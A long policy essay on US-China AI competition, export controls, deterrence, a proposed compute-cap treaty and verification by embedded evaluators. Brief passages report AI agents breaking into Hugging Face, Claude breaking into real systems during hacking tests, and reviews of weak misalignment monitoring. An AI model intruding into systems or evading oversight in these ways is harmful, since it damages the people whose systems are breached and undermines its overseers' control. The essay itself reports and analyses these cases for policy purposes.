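Developers can make up for missing chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China described federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Distillation might explain Kimi K3's uneven results, because a developer can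 copy only what the stronger model will output, and American companies guard hacking skills more closely than web design.

Acting alone, American developers can make their models harder to copy, and apparently they have. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on a model a quarter of the size, and says a new design lets it match models of two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the company has slowed less than the delay to the larger model suggests.

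Chinese developers can also learn from one another's published work, even if American companies publish nothing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes how most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, so that wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March, others had built over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Some plans for pacing would give Chinese developers more to learn from, such as the AI Futures Project's rule that developers publish their safety research with its code.

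Since Chinese developers learn partly from American models, they may slow down when American developers do. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Chinese progress is independent and the other half rises and falls with American progress, so that Chinese speed is c = 0.5 + 0.5r when American speed is r. If American developers go at half speed, c drops to 0.75, and a six-month lead lasts 24 months instead of 12. If they pause completely, c drops to 0.5, and the lead lasts 12 months instead of six. In practice, the effect would be delayed, because a developer six months behind still has six months of better American models to study. It would also depend on the type of slowdown. A rule that moved compute from research to serving customers would leave plenty of American output to copy, while holding back new models would leave less.

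### The chip rule of November 19

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might pass them on, though it exempts qualifying American companies. The department's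 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to keep companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted by The Business Times. If each release were still as big a step as before, c would fall to 0.5 for Moonshot. American developers could then go at half speed indefinitely without Moonshot catching up, or, if they had a six-month lead, pause for a year before it did.

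That is too much to conclude from one anonymous forecast. The company hasn't lost all its access, and the government can still grant licenses. More importantly, c depends on whichever Chinese developer is fastest, and others may have more chips at home. But the forecast suggests that control over chips can lengthen a slowdown more than any realistic improvement in the American lead. No change in L in the table above has an effect equivalent to cutting c from 1 to 0.5.

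In early December, Congress was considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). One proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

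### Do export controls help or hurt a slowdown?

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls," and argues that coordinated pacing need not end the American lead. The controls keep c down, which gives American developers more time to go slowly. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic urged tighter controls in July, before Amodei came out for pacing. A company that competes with Chinese developers gains from such controls whether or not anyone slows down.

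Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to make its own chips. Huang would like to sell more chips there, but some evidence supports the argument. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors. Fortune (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, which would put it at most about five months behind them in July. The analyst Paul Triolo told the magazine that such a feat "would have been inconceivable in October 2022."

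One model doesn't show that China can make enough chips for all its developers, and the companies now complaining about lost access evidently don't think it can. The disagreement is partly about timing. If the controls hold c at 0.8 for some years before Chinese chips raise it above 1, American developers who want to go at half speed for 20 months are better off with the controls. The controls may not help an agreement meant to last a decade or more, because by then China might not need American chips, and Washington could no longer bargain with them.

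The other complaint is that the controls undermine the trust a deal would need. If the United States keeps them no matter what China does, they slow China down but give it no reason to slow itself down. Chinese officials could also reasonably see an American slowdown combined with tighter controls as an attempt to keep the American lead at a slower pace. The controls would work better as leverage if Washington said what China could do to have them eased, which is hard to reconcile with "holding the line." The Commerce Department can ease its own rule by issuing licenses, but under the AI Overwatch Act Congress could block chip sales that a president had promised in a deal.

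Amodei's position is stronger for a short slowdown without China. The controls already exist, and lifting them first would reduce how long American developers could slow, for no certain gain. The critics' case gets stronger the longer the slowdown has to last, and a slowdown much longer than a year needs China's agreement anyway.

### Competition from free models

American companies could lose customers to cheap Chinese open-weight models well before the United States lost its technical lead. Axios noted that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but ranked above it in users' votes. A think tank report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) found that Chinese models sold for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American ones.

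The congressional investigation found that American businesses of every size are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. It received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Many of these customers don't need the best model, so they have little reason to pay for it, and they would have even less if a slowdown narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. American developers would then have less revenue to spend on chips. The pressure on them may ease somewhat as Chinese developers try to make money. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

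Open-weight models also limit what a developer can achieve by holding back a dangerous model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back in April. The committee adds that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Holding Mythos back kept that ability out of general circulation for about five months. Defenders can fix a lot of software in five months, but a longer American delay wouldn't have given them more time.

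### Threatening sabotage instead of agreeing

Export controls hold a rival back by denying it supplies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes holding rivals back with the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI and later took charge of AI at Meta. They argue that a state about to gain overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

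A state would first spy on a rival's AI projects. If it saw one that threatened its survival, it could use covert cyberattacks to corrupt training runs or damage equipment, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centers. Expecting this, neither side would rush to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain these steps to one another in advance, and that they build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

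If this threat worked, American developers could slow down with much less worry about being overtaken. China could catch up, but it couldn't go past the point that would provoke an attack. China could make the same threat, which would hold back American developers too. Companies have no equivalent, because sabotaging a competitor's data center would be a crime.

The nuclear comparison is weak in places. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project may look much like an ordinary one. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that intelligence agencies could miss a real breakthrough or mistake harmless work for one. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND Corporation paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. If a project's owner has copies of the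 model elsewhere, an attack on a data center only delays the project. A state that expected an attack would also have strong reason to hide and scatter its chips.

Deterrence can work even when the line is somewhat vague, because a government that isn't sure where it is may stay well back from it. Vagueness is more dangerous when an attack is easy to carry out and to deny. The Hugging Face attack is a warning, because OpenAI was slow to trace it to its own agents. If those agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether this was an accident or the first step of the escalation that MAIM describes.

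Even an effective threat of sabotage would only limit how far AI development went. Developers in both countries could still race to the point at which the other side would attack, with the same haste and the same accidents along the way. Each government would also need to know how close the other was to that point. That would require much of the same information that an agreement would have provided, but spies would have to gather it instead of inspectors.

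## What Washington and Beijing want and have agreed

A slowdown much longer than a year would need China's agreement. By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Neither had promised to slow its developers down.

### What the American government wants

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race" and sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan's rationale is that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the race (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

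Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Better verification of China's actions therefore wouldn't be enough to change his mind.

Trump's officials worry about misuse, and under the Action Plan government testers check whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. But that worry is a reason to keep dangerous models away from criminals and foreign governments, which American developers can do without slowing down.

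Americans who fear losing control of AI often also distrust the Chinese government, suspecting that it would sign an agreement, keep working in secret and use the slowdown to catch up. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

### What the Chinese government wants

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is more about using AI than inventing it, and aims for over 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. Factories and hospitals can use models slightly behind the best, so China might lose less than the United States from a limit on the most advanced models, and more from a limit on computing power in general. The Chinese armed forces also want AI for what their strategists call "intelligentized" warfare.

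The Communist Party also wants control over AI at home. Since August 2023, public chatbots in China have had to uphold "core socialist values," and their makers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. An AI that nobody controlled would threaten the Party as well as everyone else. A government standards committee warned in 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Xi Jinping often says that AI must stay under human control, which applies to that danger but also suits a government that wants to decide what chatbots say.

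Chinese officials are also suspicious of slowdowns. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures," a clear reference to American export controls. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* judged that the Chinese government wanted to buy time and head off new tariffs and controls. Beijing would be much more likely to accept a shared ceiling on capability than a stop on a fixed date, because the stop would preserve the American lead.

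### Where Chinese scientists and companies differ

Some of China's best-known scientists go further than their government. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Chinese government has not called for one. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction.

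Some Chinese companies have much bolder ambitions than getting AI into factories. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Neither man would welcome a cap on computing power. But Chinese companies have fewer ways than American ones to resist an order from their government, so Beijing could probably make them comply with any agreement it signed.

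### Three years of talks

| Meeting | What both governments put in writing about AI | What one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 1, 2023 | The most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | |
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | Nothing | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: objections to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | |
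| Beijing, May 13–15, 2026 | Nothing | The leaders talked about guardrails for AI |
| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents | US: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Nothing | US: "joint guardrails," and humans involved in military decisions. China: Xi's call for human control |

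Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration at a summit in Britain. The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments specifically about AI, and they did not hold a second under President Biden. The Lima sentence is the firmest of these commitments because both governments published it in nearly the same words. But it restricts only one use of AI, and neither side offered a way to check compliance.

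The next three meetings took place under Trump. In May, the two sides signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two governments' accounts of that summit and found that they used the phrase "strategic stability" for different things, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) published a more hopeful Chinese view, that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

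*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) counts a meeting of officials before the September summit as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, though they had discussed AI earlier in Geneva. The summit made the dialogue official. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI seventh of eight items. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI," with the next exchange in November.

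*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together. They match closely, except that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence," while the English version of the Chinese text still says "AI." The difference would matter in a treaty, because a ban on superintelligence in the researchers' sense would affect nothing now on sale, but a ban on what Trump calls super intelligence would cover every chatbot. Neither text specifies which incidents the new channel is for or what each side has to report.

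The record of Shenzhen is weaker. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump, without giving details, said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails." BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses a slightly different phrase and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI the same day. His two statements are compatible if he wants a private understanding with Xi and no international regulator.

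The military part comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." He added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention any such agreement. It presents as Xi's own view that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans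 in charge of military AI* (2026).

A developer in either country could train the largest model it can afford, use that model to design the next one, and still comply with every item in the table.

### China's rules and proposals

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its rules don't limit how fast companies develop it either. The 2023 rules on chatbots apply to services for the Chinese public and exempt companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore use an unregistered model for its own research, a gap that also weakens American and European rules.

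On July 26, 2025, three days after the American Action Plan came out, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Much of the 13-point plan concerns spreading AI, through shared infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Its safety proposals include risk assessment, sharing information about threats and common standards. At the Shanghai conference where the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in the city. An organization devoted to spreading AI would be a strange place to negotiate a slowdown, though governments could in principle add that task later. The United States is also unlikely to join. Its Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected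 "centralized control and global governance of AI."

Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of their American rivals. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior and protect their data, but named no result that would make them stop. Zhipu had already made stronger promises in Seoul. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, published a voluntary framework that does define "red lines" developers shouldn't cross.

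### What scientists from both countries have agreed

Unofficial meetings have produced much more specific statements. Since October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yao, Zhang, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind today's models. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines against AI that seeks power, deceives its makers or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Another red line was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance."

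That last rule comes closest to limiting the pace of AI development. It would prohibit fully automatic self-improvement, but a company could still let AI do nearly all the work if staff approved each step. The rule would therefore slow progress only if approval took time.

In Venice that September, the scientists recommended that countries prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set verifiable red lines and developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. These recommendations are not binding, but they are evidence that experts from the two countries can agree on wording much closer to a treaty than anything their presidents have approved. Some of the Chinese participants also advise their government.

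### A full treaty text

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what a complete agreement might contain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

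The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could put more than 10²³ operations into improving one.

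Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have 120 days to move them to declared sites where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of this size would be of little use for training a new frontier model. It would be more useful for improving an old one, because it could pass the limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks.

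Limiting chips would not be enough if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which nobody has to report, would produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ run does today. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research into more powerful general AI, much more efficient training and better AI chips. It would allow work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

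An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Below it, a technical body would track chips and adjust the limits. Its director-general could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval.

Under the trade terms, members would normally be free to sell one another AI chips, so China could buy what the United States now withholds. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so Washington could still keep China from building up its own chip industry and then leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. A Chinese official might instead see the halt as preserving that lead, since American companies could keep using their better models while it lasted. Both views are partly right, because the United States would keep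 its current advantage but lose the chance to extend it.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the hardware, whether the target was a member or an outsider. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

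### Would it hold?

The vetoes are a serious weakness. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council. If American spies found a secret data center in China, the Chinese government could block the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty. The United States could do the same for its own sites, and if it bombed the Chinese data center, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. The treaty could work well against smaller countries, but enforcement between its two founders would ultimately depend on the threat of sabotage.

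A reasonable defense of the veto is that neither government would join without one, and each would still have its own intelligence agencies and inspectors at the other's declared sites. A government that refused an inspection would also give the other a strong reason to suspect it. Still, responding to a refused inspection with an airstrike on a nuclear power would be a frightening way to settle a dispute, and calling the airstrike lawful wouldn't oblige China to accept it.

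AI progress has also made part of the text out of date. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. They warned that once models could, an agreement would need to control how people run them as well, through more invasive measures. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research suggests that models have reached that point or are close to it. An agreement written today would need something like the proposed freeze on using advanced models for AI research.

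Each government would also have trouble with particular clauses at home. Members would have to offer asylum to people who reported violations, and to their families. It is hard to imagine the Chinese government letting its AI researchers report its violations and take asylum abroad. The ban also covers teaching and publishing prohibited research, which could be challenged in the United States under the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues note that American courts have never settled whether the similar secrecy rules for nuclear weapons are constitutional.

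Critics might add that a system for tracking researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because successfully building superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon, but less so if it is decades away, because people would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a distant danger.

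They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they hope that leaders who understood the danger would act. Most people would probably agree if they believed the risk was that high, but Trump evidently doesn't believe it is. A milder agreement could use the same mechanisms to slow AI development rather than halt it. For example, the council could raise the limit on training a little every year.

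### Smaller deals

An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a treaty. The US government could use it to explain quickly that a break-in by American AI agents was an accident. Under a future pacing agreement, it would also help with false alarms, since a government suspected of cheating could give its side before the other went back to racing. Amodei has applauded the plan.

A second possible deal would target misuse by third parties. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks in September, Xi suggested that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither military would have to give anything up to keep hacking tools from criminals. But an effective deal would have to cover open-weight models, which Roytburg describes Beijing using to win friends abroad. China would therefore have to make most of the concessions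 in a serious agreement on misuse, and would probably want chips or something else in return.

Scher and colleagues would also start small, with measures to build confidence and make each side's work more visible. Leaders might then take credit for the small deal and stop there. An incident channel would be a first step toward pacing if it required both governments to report accidents involving unreleased models, because they would then have to learn what their own developers were doing and agree on what counts as dangerous. A telephone line that neither government has to use would mostly be a substitute for pacing. The September texts are closer to the optional line, although the dialogue could still add obligations. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention the exchange planned for November.

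### The part other countries could play

A deal between only two countries wouldn't last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The treaty they propose would pressure other countries to join by making it hard for countries outside it to buy AI chips.

A few of those countries have leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Their governments could help enforce a limit, or undermine one by supplying whoever stayed outside it. They probably couldn't impose a slowdown on both the United States and China, because Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American protection and China is building its own supply chain.

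Other countries can also host talks between Washington and Beijing. Britain got both governments to sign the same declaration in 2023, and in 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for safety research. Hosting is easier for a country that neither side regards as a competitor in AI.

Taiwan would be the hardest case, since inspectors would need to enter its chip factories and Beijing doesn't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the inspection of Taiwan's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, but it allows international inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would work only if China tolerated it, and in Shenzhen Xi raised Taiwan with Trump right after AI, telling him the American side should "do the right thing."

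## Checking that others have slowed

Verification has to be fast as well as accurate, because a cheater gains more the longer the cheating goes undiscovered. American developers can let outsiders into their offices under contracts that a court will enforce. The American and Chinese governments would have to rely much more on what they can count, photograph or spy on. Those methods are enough to check some kinds of slowdown but are nearly useless for others.

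### What there is to see

Total compute is the easiest to check, because only a handful of companies make AI chips, and tens of thousands of chips in one place need a large building, a power supply and a cooling system. A single training run is harder to detect. From outside, a data center that is training a new model looks much like one that is serving customers, so inspectors need records of what the chips did, or instruments that can distinguish the two uses.

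Internal use of AI for research is even harder to detect. A model that designs an experiment for the company's own engineers runs on the same chips and produces the same kind of text as one that plans a customer's holiday, so only someone who reads the company's logs can tell the two uses apart. Software progress is the hardest to detect, because a better training method may be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head. Outsiders notice it only when models improve faster than their compute would explain.

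Designing an agreement is difficult because the more promising limits are harder to check. A cap on the size of training runs is fairly easy to check but misses much of today's progress. A waiting period restricts internal use, which outsiders cannot check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. They would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), employee-like access should let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. An ordinary outside tester gets one model for a short time and can't learn what else the company is training. Under a pacing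 agreement, an evaluator with an employee's access could look up how many chips a project was using and which model the company's research agents ran on.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic gave the six-person METR team workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can make it remove some sensitive details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs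 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have a legal right to see a bank's records and whose agencies can order the bank to change what it does. Embedded evaluators have only the access that the company chooses to give. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

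Critics are right that METR lacks authority, which only a law could give it. But authority alone doesn't ensure that a company fixes the problems its supervisors find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors who had both the access and the legal power that METR lacks.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a legislative framework that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. This would improve on the White House Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

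### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR has been tougher on Anthropic than its social ties would suggest. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

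For this review, published on October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the new access, so they could show that Anthropic's argument had gaps but couldn't check its facts. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, about the risk that AI would automate research. It agreed that this risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a staff survey in which it counted a missing answer as a "no."

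METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on November 5, was a much deeper test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

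The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to develop 20% more slowly, evaluators couldn't tell from a year of benchmark scores this noisy whether it had kept the promise, because the interval's lower bound of 1.5 is already about 20% below 1.9. They could probably detect a full stop from such data, but to detect a mild slowdown they would have to check what goes into the research, such as compute.

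METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part of the plan midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. Any agreement that capped capability research at 15% of compute would depend on this measurement. The episode shows that a company that controls its evaluators' access can end a check before it produces a result, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic had something to hide.

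METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review, when it could have vetoed the whole review. Deeper access gave METR more information it had to keep confidential, so the public and Anthropic's rivals received a better-informed verdict but less of the evidence behind it.

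Even so, the access revealed something outsiders couldn't have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If an agreement had made a doubling of research speed the trigger for a slowdown, a rival who read only the public report would not have known how close Anthropic was to that trigger.

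Giving outsiders access can also make a company examine itself more carefully. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a fourth case in a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

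Other developers have allowed narrower visits. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Later in the year, two researchers, one employed by METR and the other by Redwood Research, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new weaknesses, according to METR. SpaceX's AI business wasn't in the pilot, and if one company stays out, the others may not trust the arrangement.

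### Staff, whistleblowers and cloud companies

Companies also learn about one another from people who change jobs. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers move freely between the San Francisco laboratories. They aren't allowed to reveal trade secrets, but if a new colleague isn't surprised by a result, their former employer may already have known it. This information is free and arrives constantly, but it is patchy and no basis for accusing anyone. Changing jobs can also compromise evaluators. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who turned it down, and that METR had a colleague review that person's work.

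Whistleblowers can report specific violations, such as a training run that the company never declared. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a hidden run when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%.

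Whistleblowers are a weaker safeguard between countries. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret government project would risk far more than a job. By the same arithmetic, if each of 200 people had only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would again be 18%. Americans who revealed a classified project would risk prison as well. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about a secret project, so fewer could report it.

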